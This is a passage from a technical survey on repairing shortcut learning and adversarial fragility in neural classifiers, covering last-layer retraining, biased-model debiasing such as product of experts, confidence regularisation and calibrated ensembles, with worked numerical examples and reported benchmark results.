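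To find out what the successful attacks exploited, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different seeds. If an altered image also changes these networks' answers, the attack has probably manipulated a feature of the data that all of them learned. If their answers hardly change, the attack has found a flaw specific to the attacked network, which they call an "adversarial bug". They measured how far the attack moved the four networks' average output and divided this by the typical distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the attack changed the average output as much as replacing the image with one of the other class typically would.

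At the limit of 8, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on robustified images scored below 0.1. Most of them worked through features that the other networks shared, so the fragile features had come back. If Li and colleagues were right, most of the attacks should have been bugs instead. When used as a filter, the network produced images that looked like those from a standard network's filter.

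One explanation is that robust features are partly made of fragile ones. An image that contains a robust feature therefore also contains its fragile parts, and ordinary training can learn those parts instead. This argument relies on a visual comparison of images and assumes that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features, but it fits the numbers better than the rival explanation does.

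Bugs also exist, and they need a different repair. With a limit of 3, 39.6% of successful attacks on a standard network scored below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, reduced this to 16.2%. But it didn't make the shared features any harder to manipulate. The change to each pixel value needed to manipulate them averaged 0.013 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with or without the method, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

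### Retraining only the last layer

A team can also change how the trained network uses its features, without altering the images. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Share of training birds on their usual background | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
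|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without images of waterbirds on land could recognise birds when the background was removed. It had learned what birds look like, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. The repair therefore keeps the earlier layers and uses logistic regression to fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. This takes minutes, and it works much better if the network did not train on those images.

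In the running example, the last layer consists of the two features' weights. Refitting it on balanced data gives the spurious feature a weight of zero, as reweighting the failures with λ = 19 did.

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for cases in which the earlier layers fail to learn the core feature. They used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder-to-classify image in the bottom half, which determined the correct label. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new linear classifier could still use the networks' internal features to classify the bottom half if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label 99% of the time, the classifier worked for all three types of image. The Waterbirds networks also had the advantage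 of earlier training on ImageNet.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, last-layer retraining can raise worst-group accuracy but the repaired model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Projecting onto robust directions

Last-layer retraining needs someone to name the spurious feature. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, proposed a way to choose features without naming any. Their method takes the network's internal features on the training data and finds the independent directions in which they vary (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). It then scores each direction u for each class c:

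score = λ · (β · u)²

Here λ is the amount of variation along u, and β is the last layer's weight vector for class c. For each class, the method keeps the K directions with the highest scores and removes the rest from the last layer's weights.

Suppose λ is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, and the last layer's weights along them are 0.5 and 1.5. The directions' scores are 4 × 0.5² = 1 and 0.25 × 1.5² = 0.56, so with K = 1 the method keeps the first. An attacker who can shift the internal features by 0.5 in any direction can now change the class score by up to 0.25, whereas the same shift along the second direction would have changed it by 0.75 before that direction was removed.

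Singh and colleagues derive the score from a lower bound on robustness in a simplified model, without measuring any actual attack, and they show that it also measures how informative a direction is. The method therefore tends to keep a spurious feature that predicts the training labels well. In the running example with K = 1, it keeps the direction in which both features point to the same label and gives the two equal weight, so the classifier has to guess at random whenever they disagree. Its accuracy is 87.5% on the training distribution, 65% when the spurious feature is noise and 45% when it is mostly reversed, in each case halfway between the original classifier and one that uses only the robust feature.

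The gains on real networks were small. Against attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8, a standard network's accuracy rose from 1.02% to 4.35%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.28% to 88.53%. An adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack rose from 42.20% to 43.29%, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.31 points. The method takes little compute, though, because it changes the last layer only once and doesn't slow predictions.

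### Correcting internal states at prediction time

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, brought the repair loop inside a single prediction. They treat a network's layers as successive moments in a process that a controller can steer. Ordinary images produce internal states that lie close to a certain surface, which the method learns from training data. When a new input arrives, the controller looks for small corrections that bring its states back towards that surface. In simplified form, it chooses a correction u for each layer's state h to minimise

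Σ over layers of [ distance(h + u)² + c · ‖u‖² ]

where "distance" means distance from the surface and c sets the price of a correction. For a single layer with two numbers as its state, suppose that ordinary images always have 0 as the second number and that an attacked image produces (3, 0.8). With c = 0.25, the best correction to the second number is −0.8/1.25 = −0.64, which leaves 0.16.

The controller needs no information about the attack, but it can correct only states that lie off the surface. If the attack had moved the first number from 3 to 2, the state would still lie on the surface and the controller would do nothing. The controller may also fail to correct the state for a waterbird in a forest, since the training data contain both forests and waterbirds. In the running example, all four combinations of the two features occur in training, so no input is unusual.

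Defences that adapt to each input have also been hard to evaluate. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work that found most of them were less robust than first reported. In their own comparison, an adversarially trained network with no added defence had 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two adaptive defences (neither is the controller above) lowered accuracy to 58.70% and 57.23%, and predictions took roughly eight times and twice as long, respectively. The fixed projection raised accuracy to 60.72%.

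| Repair | What the team needs in advance | Extra work for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Robustified training set | An adversarially trained network, and so a chosen type and size of attack | None |
| Last-layer retraining | The identity of the spurious feature and a small set balanced on it | None |
| Robust Feature Inference | The training data and a value for K | None |
| Closed-loop control | The internal states that ordinary data produce | A search for corrections |

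### What an interaction is

All of these methods treat features as things to keep or drop one at a time. But a network's output can also depend on combinations. An interaction is the part of an output that two features produce jointly and neither produces alone. If f is the output, the interaction between features A and B is

f(A and B) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

Suppose two drugs are each harmless alone but dangerous together. The last column of the table shows the predictions that minimize average squared error for a model that can only add up a separate effect for each drug, assuming all four cases are equally common.

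| Drug A | Drug B | Risk of a serious reaction | Best prediction without an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | −5% |
| Yes | No | 5% | 15% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 15% |
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 35% |

The interaction is 45 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 40 percentage points. A model without it predicts three times the true risk for patients on one drug, too low a risk for patients on both, and an impossible negative risk for patients on neither. A repair that suppresses interactions in general would cause similar errors wherever the true rule depends on a combination of features.

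The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the output. In the running example, the log-odds of the two features add up, so the features interact only on the probability scale. If both features point to a label, its probability is 98.7%. With only the robust feature it is 80%, with only the spurious one 95%, and with neither 50%. The interaction is 98.7 − 80 − 95 + 50 = −26.3 points, because two strong pieces of evidence can't push a probability above 100%.

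Some shortcuts involve hardly any interaction between features. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's raw class scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Removing interactions would leave that shortcut almost intact, because the background affects the scores on its own.

### Do attacks work through interactions?

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, measured interactions between parts of an image. How strongly two patches interact can depend on which other patches are visible, so they averaged over contexts of a given size:

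I(m) = average over sets S of m other patches of [ f(S, A, B) − f(S, A) − f(S, B) + f(S) ]

An interaction of low order m appears when little else in the image is visible, and one of high order appears only when most of the image is. The researchers found that adversarial perturbations mainly change high-order interactions, and that the robustness of adversarially trained networks comes from low-order interactions specific to each category.

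These findings show that high-order interactions are associated with vulnerability, but not that suppressing them would protect a network. An attacker changes the whole image at once, so effects that depend on the whole image may change most even if they don't cause the error. Adversarial training also alters much more than interactions, so the robustness it provides may have other causes.

Dropout, a common training technique, is a simple way to suppress interactions. It sets randomly chosen inputs or internal units to zero at each step. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2022) points out that an interaction among k inputs survives a step only if all k inputs do, which has probability (1 − p)^k when the dropout rate is p. Ten inputs contain 210 possible sets of four, which gives a network many chances to find a false pattern. At a dropout rate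 of 50%, a single input survives half the time but a set of four survives only 6.25% of the time, so on average about 13 of the 210 sets are intact at any step.

Lengerich and colleagues recommend higher dropout rates where spurious high-order interactions are a concern. They use "order" to mean the number of inputs that interact, not the amount of context, so their result doesn't carry over directly to the interactions that Ren and colleagues measured. During training, dropout also penalises real interactions, such as the drug interaction above, as readily as false ones.

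### Entangled features

The leaking filter suggested that robust features contain fragile ones, an idea that Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had tested directly in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. A fragile feature might respond to a dataset artefact unrelated to the object, in which case a team can remove it without affecting the robust features. But it might instead respond to a small part of something meaningful, such as a cat's whiskers, and removing it would then also remove part of the robust feature for the cat.

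The researchers trained classifiers on relabelled images like those of Ilyas and colleagues, in which only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the classifiers on robustified images, in which only robust features should be useful. If robust and non-robust features had nothing in common, the classifiers should have done no better than chance.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 (chance: 10%) | ImageNet-9 (chance: 11.1%) |
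|---|---|---|
| Random wrong class | 21.4% to 23.4% | 24.3% to 31.4% |
| Fixed wrong class | 11.1% to 14.3% | 21.8% to 24.4% |

The ranges cover test sets made with four robust networks of different strengths. The second row is more convincing because any robust feature those classifiers had learned would have pointed to the wrong class and pushed accuracy below chance. But the margin on CIFAR-10 is small, and if robustified images still contain fragile features, as Crawford and colleagues argue, the classifiers may have learned those directly. Both readings imply that a filter can't cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

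In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose that ordinary training leaves each neuron tuned to one pattern plus a faint mixture of many others, and that adversarial training removes the mixture. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.03 on each of 400 others. An ordinary image contains perhaps five of the others at full strength, which adds at most 0.15. An attacker who adds each of the 400 at a tenth of full strength adds 0.03 × 0.1 × 400 = 1.2, more than the neuron's own pattern would contribute. Measuring accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal this weakness.

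### Features that share neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share them, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Suppose three features share two neurons, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The network's reading of the first feature is then

a − 0.5b − 0.5c

where a, b and c are the true strengths of the three. If only the first is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1. An attacker who raises b and c to 1 brings it down to 0 without touching a. This interference isn't an interaction in the sense of the drug example, because the three contributions simply add up. It becomes one only when a later, non-linear step acts on the sum.

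Two papers from 2025 link superposition to adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that the arrangement of the features predicts the form of the attack. They found similar patterns in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. They report only the effect of adversarial training on superposition in ResNet-18, a network of realistic size.

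The evidence that removing mixtures or interference makes a network robust is strongest for the smallest networks. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training makes a two-layer network robust on idealised data, while ordinary training does not, and researchers can control superposition directly in the toy models. In larger networks, researchers usually intervene with adversarial training itself, so it is unclear whether less interference makes the network robust or is a side effect of whatever does.

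### What removal costs

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) measured what five medical image classifiers gain from fragile features. They compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features, and with networks trained only on fragile features through random relabelling. The table shows accuracy averaged over classes for two of the datasets, PathMNIST (tissue slides) and OctMNIST (scans of the retina). "Corrupted" images have faults such as added noise, blur or changed contrast.

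| Dataset and test images | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ordinary | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| PathMNIST, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, ordinary | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| OctMNIST, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Using only non-robust features gave 59.24% accuracy on ordinary PathMNIST images, compared with 11% for guessing. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of these features, lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points across the five datasets. On corrupted images, the adversarially trained networks did better on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays.

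For PathMNIST, the two networks would be equally accurate overall if about 37% of the images were corrupted. If fewer were corrupted, removing the fragile features would lower average accuracy. This break-even point applies only to these artificial corruptions. Mouton and colleagues used 32-by-32-pixel images and did not test data from other hospitals. They also note that adding similar corruptions to the standard network's training images might have narrowed the gap between the two networks.

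## Using a deliberately biased model to down-weight shortcuts in training

A team can train a network so that learning a shortcut doesn't lower its training loss, instead of cutting the shortcut out of the network. The team first trains a "biased model" that relies on the shortcut. It then trains the main model together with the biased one, so that the main model only has to learn what the biased one can't explain. Afterwards the team discards the biased model and uses the main one alone.

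Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, applied this to answering questions about photographs. Their biased model receives only the type of question and learns, for instance, that the usual answer to "How many...?" is 2. Since the biased model already supplies that guess during training, the main model can improve the combined prediction mainly by using the picture.

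### The product of experts

The standard way to combine the two models is a product of experts:

p_joint = softmax( log p_main + log p_bias )

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In this formula, it gives the product of the two models' probabilities for each answer, rescaled. With only two possible answers, this is the same as adding the models' log-odds. Training minimises the loss of the joint prediction but adjusts only the main model.

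He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, worked out what this does to the gradient. The pull on the main model's score for the right answer is

1 − p_joint(right answer)

The main model learns nothing from an example if the biased model is certain of the right answer, because the gradient is then zero. If the biased model gives every answer the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

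In the running example, the biased model uses only the spurious feature and assigns 95% probability to the label that feature predicts. While the main model gives both labels equal probability, the joint prediction equals the biased model's. The pull is then 0.05 on examples the biased model gets right and 0.95 on those it gets wrong, compared with 0.5 on every example in ordinary training. The ratio of 0.95 to 0.05 is 19, the same as the value of λ at which the spurious feature lost all influence. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) weights examples by how rare their group is, and also arrives at 19 when 95% of the data follows the shortcut and its two scaling constants are equal.

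Out of 1,000 training examples, the 950 that the biased model gets right pull the main model towards the spurious feature with a total weight of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5. The other 50 pull it away with a total weight of 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, so the two effects cancel. As with λ = 19, the main model uses only the robust feature and scores 80% however the spurious feature changes.

### Where the product differs from reweighting

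Clark and colleagues compared the product with a simpler method that multiplies each example's loss by 1 − p_bias(right answer). In the running example, both methods produce the same classifier. They differ when a shortcut only rules out answers. In a language-inference experiment with three labels, the researchers added a token to each example that almost never matched the right label. The biased model could exclude one label but had to split its probability between the other two, so nearly every example got the same weight. On test data with random tokens, ordinary training scored 68.1%, reweighting 70.4%, and the product 77.3%.

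The product has its own weakness, because it assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. In another experiment, a second token marked the examples on which the shortcut was unreliable. Only the main model received this token, and it learned to cancel the biased model's guess on those examples by lowering the probability of the guessed label. When used without the biased model, the main model then gave the label indicated by the shortcut an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it about 33%.

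To prevent this, Clark and colleagues multiplied log p_bias by a number g(x) that the main model learns for each input x. This "learned-mixin" raised accuracy in the second experiment from 71.9% to 75.8%. But training can set g(x) to zero and let the main model learn the shortcut, so they added a penalty against ignoring the biased model. On questions about photographs, accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, 39.9% with the plain product, 48.7% with the learned-mixin and 52.1% with the penalty added. The last figure is probably too high, because they chose the penalty's strength using the test data.

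### Where the biased model comes from

If the team knows the shortcut, it can restrict the biased model's input. For natural language inference, Clark et al. gave the biased model features such as the share of words two sentences have in common. He et al. also tried a model that reads only the second sentence, the hypothesis, and must guess whether it follows from the first.

A small network may find a shortcut that is not known in advance. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, as the biased model for training a 110-million-parameter version of BERT. They read 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, TinyBERT predicted a contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negative word such as "not". In another 43%, it predicted that the hypothesis followed from the premise,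 and the two sentences shared many words. Researchers had previously identified both shortcuts by hand.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) relied on the order in which a network learns its training examples. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour did not help predict the digit, compared with 96.4% after training on uncorrelated images. A network trained to name the colour was almost unaffected by the digits. The correlation did harm only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the intended feature, in which case the network first fitted the examples that follow the shortcut.

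Their method trains both networks at once. If p is the probability of the right label, the biased network minimises

(1 − p^q) / q

for some q between 0 and 1. This multiplies the ordinary gradient by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient and one with p = 0.04 keeps only 20%, so the biased network concentrates on what it already gets right. The main network weights each example by

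biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + main network's loss)

In the running example, if the biased network uses only the spurious feature and the main network is undecided, the weights are about 0.07 for examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and 0.81 for those where it disagrees. Their ratio of roughly 12 is well above the 4.75 needed to make the classifier follow the robust feature. Just Train Twice fixes its weight in advance, whereas Learning from Failure updates the weights throughout training.

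When 99.5% of the coloured digits followed the shortcut, the method raised accuracy on uncorrelated images from 35.3% to 63.4%. On CelebA portraits that break the correlation between gender and hair colour, it raised hair-colour accuracy from 52.5% to 81.2%. Group DRO reached 83.4%, but it needs group labels.

### Results on HANS

HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, tests whether a language-inference model relies on shared words to judge if one sentence follows from another. Each of its 30,000 examples is a pair of sentences in which the second uses only words from the first. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs, so a model that always answers "it follows" scores 50%. For example, "The judge thanked the pilot" does not imply "The pilot thanked the judge". The table shows the accuracy of standard BERT and of BERT after the repair on HANS and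 on MNLI, the dataset that supplied the training examples.

| Method | Biased model | HANS | MNLI (in-distribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, product | Word-overlap features | 62.4% → 67.9% | 84.2% → 83.0% |
| Clark and colleagues, reweighting | Word-overlap features | 62.4% → 69.2% | 84.2% → 83.5% |
| Sanh and colleagues, product | TinyBERT | 62.4% → 68.8% | 84.5% → 81.4% |
| Sanh and colleagues, product plus ordinary loss | TinyBERT | 62.4% → 67.9% | 84.5% → 83.3% |

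These averages hide a trade-off within HANS. With the plain product, Sanh and colleagues raised accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on hypotheses that don't follow, but lowered it from 98.1% to 81.1% on those that do. After the repair, accuracy on each half also varied between runs, with standard deviations of six to eight points, so the small differences between methods in the table mean little.

He and colleagues reported larger gains with hand-made overlap features. On hypotheses that only rearrange the premise's words, the F1 score for recognising those that don't follow rose from 7.8 to 70.9, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. But the repaired model trained for eight passes through the data, compared with four for the standard model. Training with a biased model that read only the hypothesis, and so couldn't measure overlap, gave an F1 score of 79.8. Some of the improvement may therefore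 come from longer training or chance.

They also tried deleting every training example that the biased model with overlap features got right. MNLI accuracy fell to 51.7%, and the new model rarely predicted entailment for HANS examples where the hypothesis did follow from the premise. It had learned the opposite bias, much as the classifier in the running example does when λ is too large.

### Confidence regularisation

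Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, traced the product's loss of in-distribution accuracy mostly to examples the biased model gets right. The main model receives little gradient from them, which in effect shrinks the training set. Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps all the examples but teaches the main model to be less sure of the biased ones:

1. Train a "teacher" in the ordinary way and record its probability p(j) for each answer j.
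2. For each example, let β be the probability that the biased model assigns to the right answer.
3. Raise every p(j) to the power 1 − β and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Train the main model to reproduce these softened probabilities.

When β is close to 1, the teacher's probabilities become almost equal across all answers, and when β is 0, they stay the same. This softening raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MNLI test accuracy almost unchanged (84.6% before, 84.7% after). The product, with the same biased model, reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on MNLI. Copying the teacher without softening reached 64.4% on HANS, so the biased model accounts for only part of the gain.

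In the running example, confidence regularisation wouldn't change any answers, because step 3 softens the teacher's probabilities without changing which answer is most probable. A main model that reproduced the softened probabilities exactly would assign about 56% to the shared answer when the features agree and 57% to the spurious feature's answer when they disagree, down from 98.7% and 82.6%. Its accuracy would still drop to 10% once the spurious feature was mostly reversed. The improvement on HANS must therefore come from how a real network generalises to sentences unlike its training data, which is harder to rely on.

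The method was also weaker when most of the training data followed the shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions and tested it on PAWS, whose question pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing.

| Training | Accuracy on duplicates | Accuracy on non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% |
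| Confidence regularisation | 91.0% | 19.8% |

The biased model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of these training examples, compared with 12% on MNLI, so many of the softened labels carried almost no information. After the researchers added 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data, confidence regularisation reached 77.1% overall and standard training reached 71.6%.

### When the method fails

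A biased model that also learns the intended task leaves the main model with nothing to learn. If the biased model in the running example were the standard classifier, its predictions would match the training distribution, so the gradients would cancel for every input and the main model would stay at 50%. Nam and colleagues saw this when they trained the biased network with the ordinary loss. Accuracy on the coloured digits was 49.9%, about the same as with no repair. The full method reached 74.0%.

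When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a biased model about ten times its size, the main model apparently learned to contradict the biased model. It scored 97% on HANS examples where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, but only 3% on those where it does. On MNLI it scored 28%, below the one-third expected from guessing.

Overconfidence can cause the same reversal in the running example. Suppose the biased model assigns 99% to the spurious feature's answer, which is right only 95% of the time. The main model then gives the spurious feature log-odds of ln 19 − ln 99 = −1.65, which outweighs the robust feature's 1.39. It answers against the spurious feature and scores 5% on the training distribution. The repair works only if the biased model's confidence is between 82.6% and 98.7%, so its calibration needs checking before training the main model.

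Like Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure also gives extra weight to mislabelled examples. If annotators mislabelled 20 of the 1,000 examples at random, the biased model would appear to get 68 wrong, and 19 of those would be labelling mistakes. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that networks tend to learn randomly labelled examples late as well, so timing doesn't distinguish them from examples where the shortcut fails. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites evidence that networks sometimes adopt shortcuts that are no easier to learn than the real task, which would undermine Learning from Failure.

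If the shortcut is always right in training, there are no errors to learn from. *BiasEdit* (2026) tested earlier debiasing methods on such data and found that they often did worse than random guessing on images where the shortcut fails. *BiasEdit* edits existing photographs to create the missing counterexamples, which improved accuracy on such images.

### Recent work and large pretrained models

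Researchers still use deliberately biased models. *EMO-Debias* (2025) adapts Learning from Failure to speech in which a listener may hear several emotions at once, and *VB-Mitigator* (2025) includes Learning from Failure in an open-source framework for comparing repairs to image models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses the older name "product of experts" for a method that gives less weight to examples on which the biased model is confident, which is closer to Clark and colleagues' reweighting than to the product formula. The paper also notes that a separate biased model increases the computation needed for training.

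According to *CURE* (2025), researchers working on pretrained language models mainly edit the words behind a shortcut or have an LLM write counterexamples. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) presents a method that needs neither a biased model nor retraining. It takes the difference between an LLM's weights before and after fine-tuning, splits this difference into components, and keeps only the largest. In tests on three instruction-tuned models, the response to shortcuts lay mostly in the smaller components. Removing them reduced the measured bias in every case and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The paper predicts that the method will fail if fine-tuning taught the model nothing except the shortcut.

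In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) train a model of the shortcut and use it as an adversary. Large image encoders such as CLIP pick up invisible traces of cameras and file compression, and these traces correlate with what a photograph shows. The researchers recompressed photographs with known settings and trained a classifier to recognise those settings from the encoder's output. They then trained an extra layer to alter the output so that the classifier would fail, while keeping the output close to the original, and alternated between the two steps. This made several widely used encoders less sensitive to compression and to traces that the training had not targeted.

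## Weighting robust and standard models in an ensemble

The repairs described so far produce a single model, which usually loses some accuracy on familiar data to do better on other data. An ensemble combines the predictions of a standard model and a robust one, so the standard model stays in use after training, unlike a biased model, which helps only during training.

In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Ananya Kumar and three colleagues gave a recipe that uses no data from the shifted distribution:

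1. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution.
2. Divide each model's raw scores by a number T, its "temperature", chosen so that the model's average confidence equals its accuracy. Confidence here means the probability that the model assigns to its own answer.
3. For each new input, average the two models' probabilities and pick the answer with the highest average.

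A higher temperature makes a model less confident without changing its answers, so a simple search finds the right value. Kumar and colleagues used only 500 examples for this step.

### Why calibration comes first

Suppose a standard model assigns 99% to answer A but is right only 70% of the time at that confidence. A robust model assigns 80% to answer B and is right 80% of the time. A and B are the only possible answers and are equally common, and the models' errors are independent.

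Adding the log-odds gives ln 99 − ln 4 = 4.60 − 1.39 = 3.21 in favour of A, a probability of 96%. Calibrating the standard model with a temperature of about 5.4 lowers its log-odds to ln(70/30) = 0.85. The sum then favours B by 0.54, a probability of 63%.

Averaging the probabilities gives the same two answers. With two classes and equal weights, averaging probabilities and adding log-probabilities both follow the more confident model, so an overconfident model decides cases it shouldn't. With more classes the two rules can differ, because a near-zero probability from one model almost rules out an answer when log-probabilities are added, but not when probabilities are averaged. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, averaging the probabilities of two uncalibrated models gave 77.5% accuracy and adding their log-probabilities gave 73.1%.

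### When no other combination does better

The theory behind the recipe adds log-probabilities. It assumes that the outputs of the standard model, s, and of the robust model, r, are independent once the true label y is known. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | s, r) ∝ P(y | s) · P(y | r) / P(y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If both models are calibrated and all labels are equally common, the label with the largest sum of log-probabilities is also the most probable one. No other rule that uses only the two outputs can have a lower error rate on the training distribution.

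The division by P(y) matters when some labels are rarer than others. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and two calibrated, independent models each put a patient's risk at 50%. Each model has raised the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, so together they raise the odds to 9:1, a risk of 90%. Adding the log-odds without the correction would give 50%.

Real models rarely meet these conditions exactly. The theorem requires the probabilities to be correct for every output a model can produce, while a single temperature only matches average confidence to average accuracy. Independence fails if a blurred photograph misleads both models, or if both use the same feature. In the running example, the best training classifier already uses the robust feature, so combining it with the robust-only classifier counts that feature twice. When both features agree on an answer, this raises the answer's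 probability from the correct 98.7% to 99.7%.

The assumption holds if the standard model uses only the spurious feature. Its confidence is then 95% on every answer, while the robust model's is 80%, so the ensemble always gives the standard model's answer. The ensemble therefore scores 95% in distribution, the same as the standard model alone.

The ensemble can beat both models only if the standard model is sometimes the less confident of the two. Suppose the spurious feature is faint in 10% of cases, and that it predicts the correct label in 70% of those cases and 97.8% of the rest. The standard model still scores 95%. If it is less confident than the robust model only in the faint cases, the ensemble follows the robust feature there and scores 96%.

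### Three kinds of shift

Kumar and colleagues proved what happens to the ensemble out of distribution in three idealised cases, as long as the labels stay equally common:

- **Suppressed features.** Both models' log-odds become wrong by the same factor. The ensemble is at least as accurate as either model, because rescaling both equally doesn't change which evidence is stronger.
- **Missing spurious features.** The standard model assigns every answer the same probability, so the ensemble gives the robust model's answer.
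- **Anticorrelated spurious features.** The standard model's evidence now points away from the right label. The ensemble's accuracy lies between those of the two models.

The first two results also hold for a mixture of suppressed and missing features. The table applies the recipe to the running example.

| Condition | Standard model | Robust model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 95% | 80% | 95% |
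| Spurious feature absent, standard model undecided | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Spurious feature random, standard model still 95% confident | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Spurious feature mostly reversed | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The second and third rows differ only in the standard model's confidence. Its confidence may fall when a bird is on a plain grey background, which gives a background detector no signal, whereas a randomly chosen habitat gives it a clear but useless one. Only the grey background fits the definition of a missing feature, so the guarantee doesn't cover the random habitat.

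Giving the standard model less weight would improve accuracy in the last two rows. The ensemble follows the robust feature once the standard model's log-odds are multiplied by less than ln 4/ln 19 = 0.47. But its accuracy is then 80% everywhere, including on the training distribution, where it was 95%. There is no intermediate weight that achieves a compromise, because each model's confidence is the same on every input.

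### Results on fourteen datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested the recipe on eleven natural shifts, such as satellite images from a new continent, new species of a familiar animal, and photographs after training on sketches. They also tested it on three shifts constructed to reverse a correlation. The robust models came from five existing methods, including group DRO, retraining only the last layer, and leaving out location or climate data that might cause errors in other places.

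| Model | ID, natural shifts | OOD, natural shifts | ID, all datasets | OOD, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% | 88.6% | 64.3% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% | 86.9% | 74.6% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% | 90.0% | 74.7% |

On the natural shifts, the ensemble had the best average accuracy both in and out of distribution (OOD). Over all fourteen datasets, its OOD accuracy was almost the same as the robust model's, and its main benefit was a three-point gain in distribution. The averages imply that it scored about 75% on the three reversed correlations, where the robust models averaged 83% and the standard ones 61%, a result that agrees with the theory.

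Part of the OOD gain probably comes from using two models of any kind. On six datasets, a pair of calibrated robust models averaged 76.2% out of distribution, compared with 76.5% for the mixed pair of one robust and one standard model, but the mixed pair was about two points better in distribution. On three of the nine in-distribution test sets for the natural shifts, the robust model was at least as accurate as the standard one, so there was no trade-off for the ensemble to remove.

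Skipping calibration lowered average OOD accuracy across all fourteen datasets from 74.7% to 73.1%. Choosing the models' weights to maximise ID accuracy lowered it further, to 72.1%. This tuning gives more weight to whichever model is better on ID data, as two of the datasets with reversed correlations illustrate. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments, the standard model was better on ID data. Tuning gave 60.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 76.0% for equal weights and 84.2% for the robust model alone. On Waterbirds, the robust model was also better on ID data, and tuning matched its 88.1%, while equal weights without calibration gave 66.9%.

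Calibration worsened out of distribution. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.6 to 11.3 percentage points for the standard models and from 2.3 to 6.8 for the robust ones. On satellite data from Africa, the standard model was six points more confident than the robust one and five points less accurate, yet the ensemble scored 60.8%, slightly above the robust model's 60.4%. Average confidence evidently matters less to the ensemble than which model is more confident on each input.

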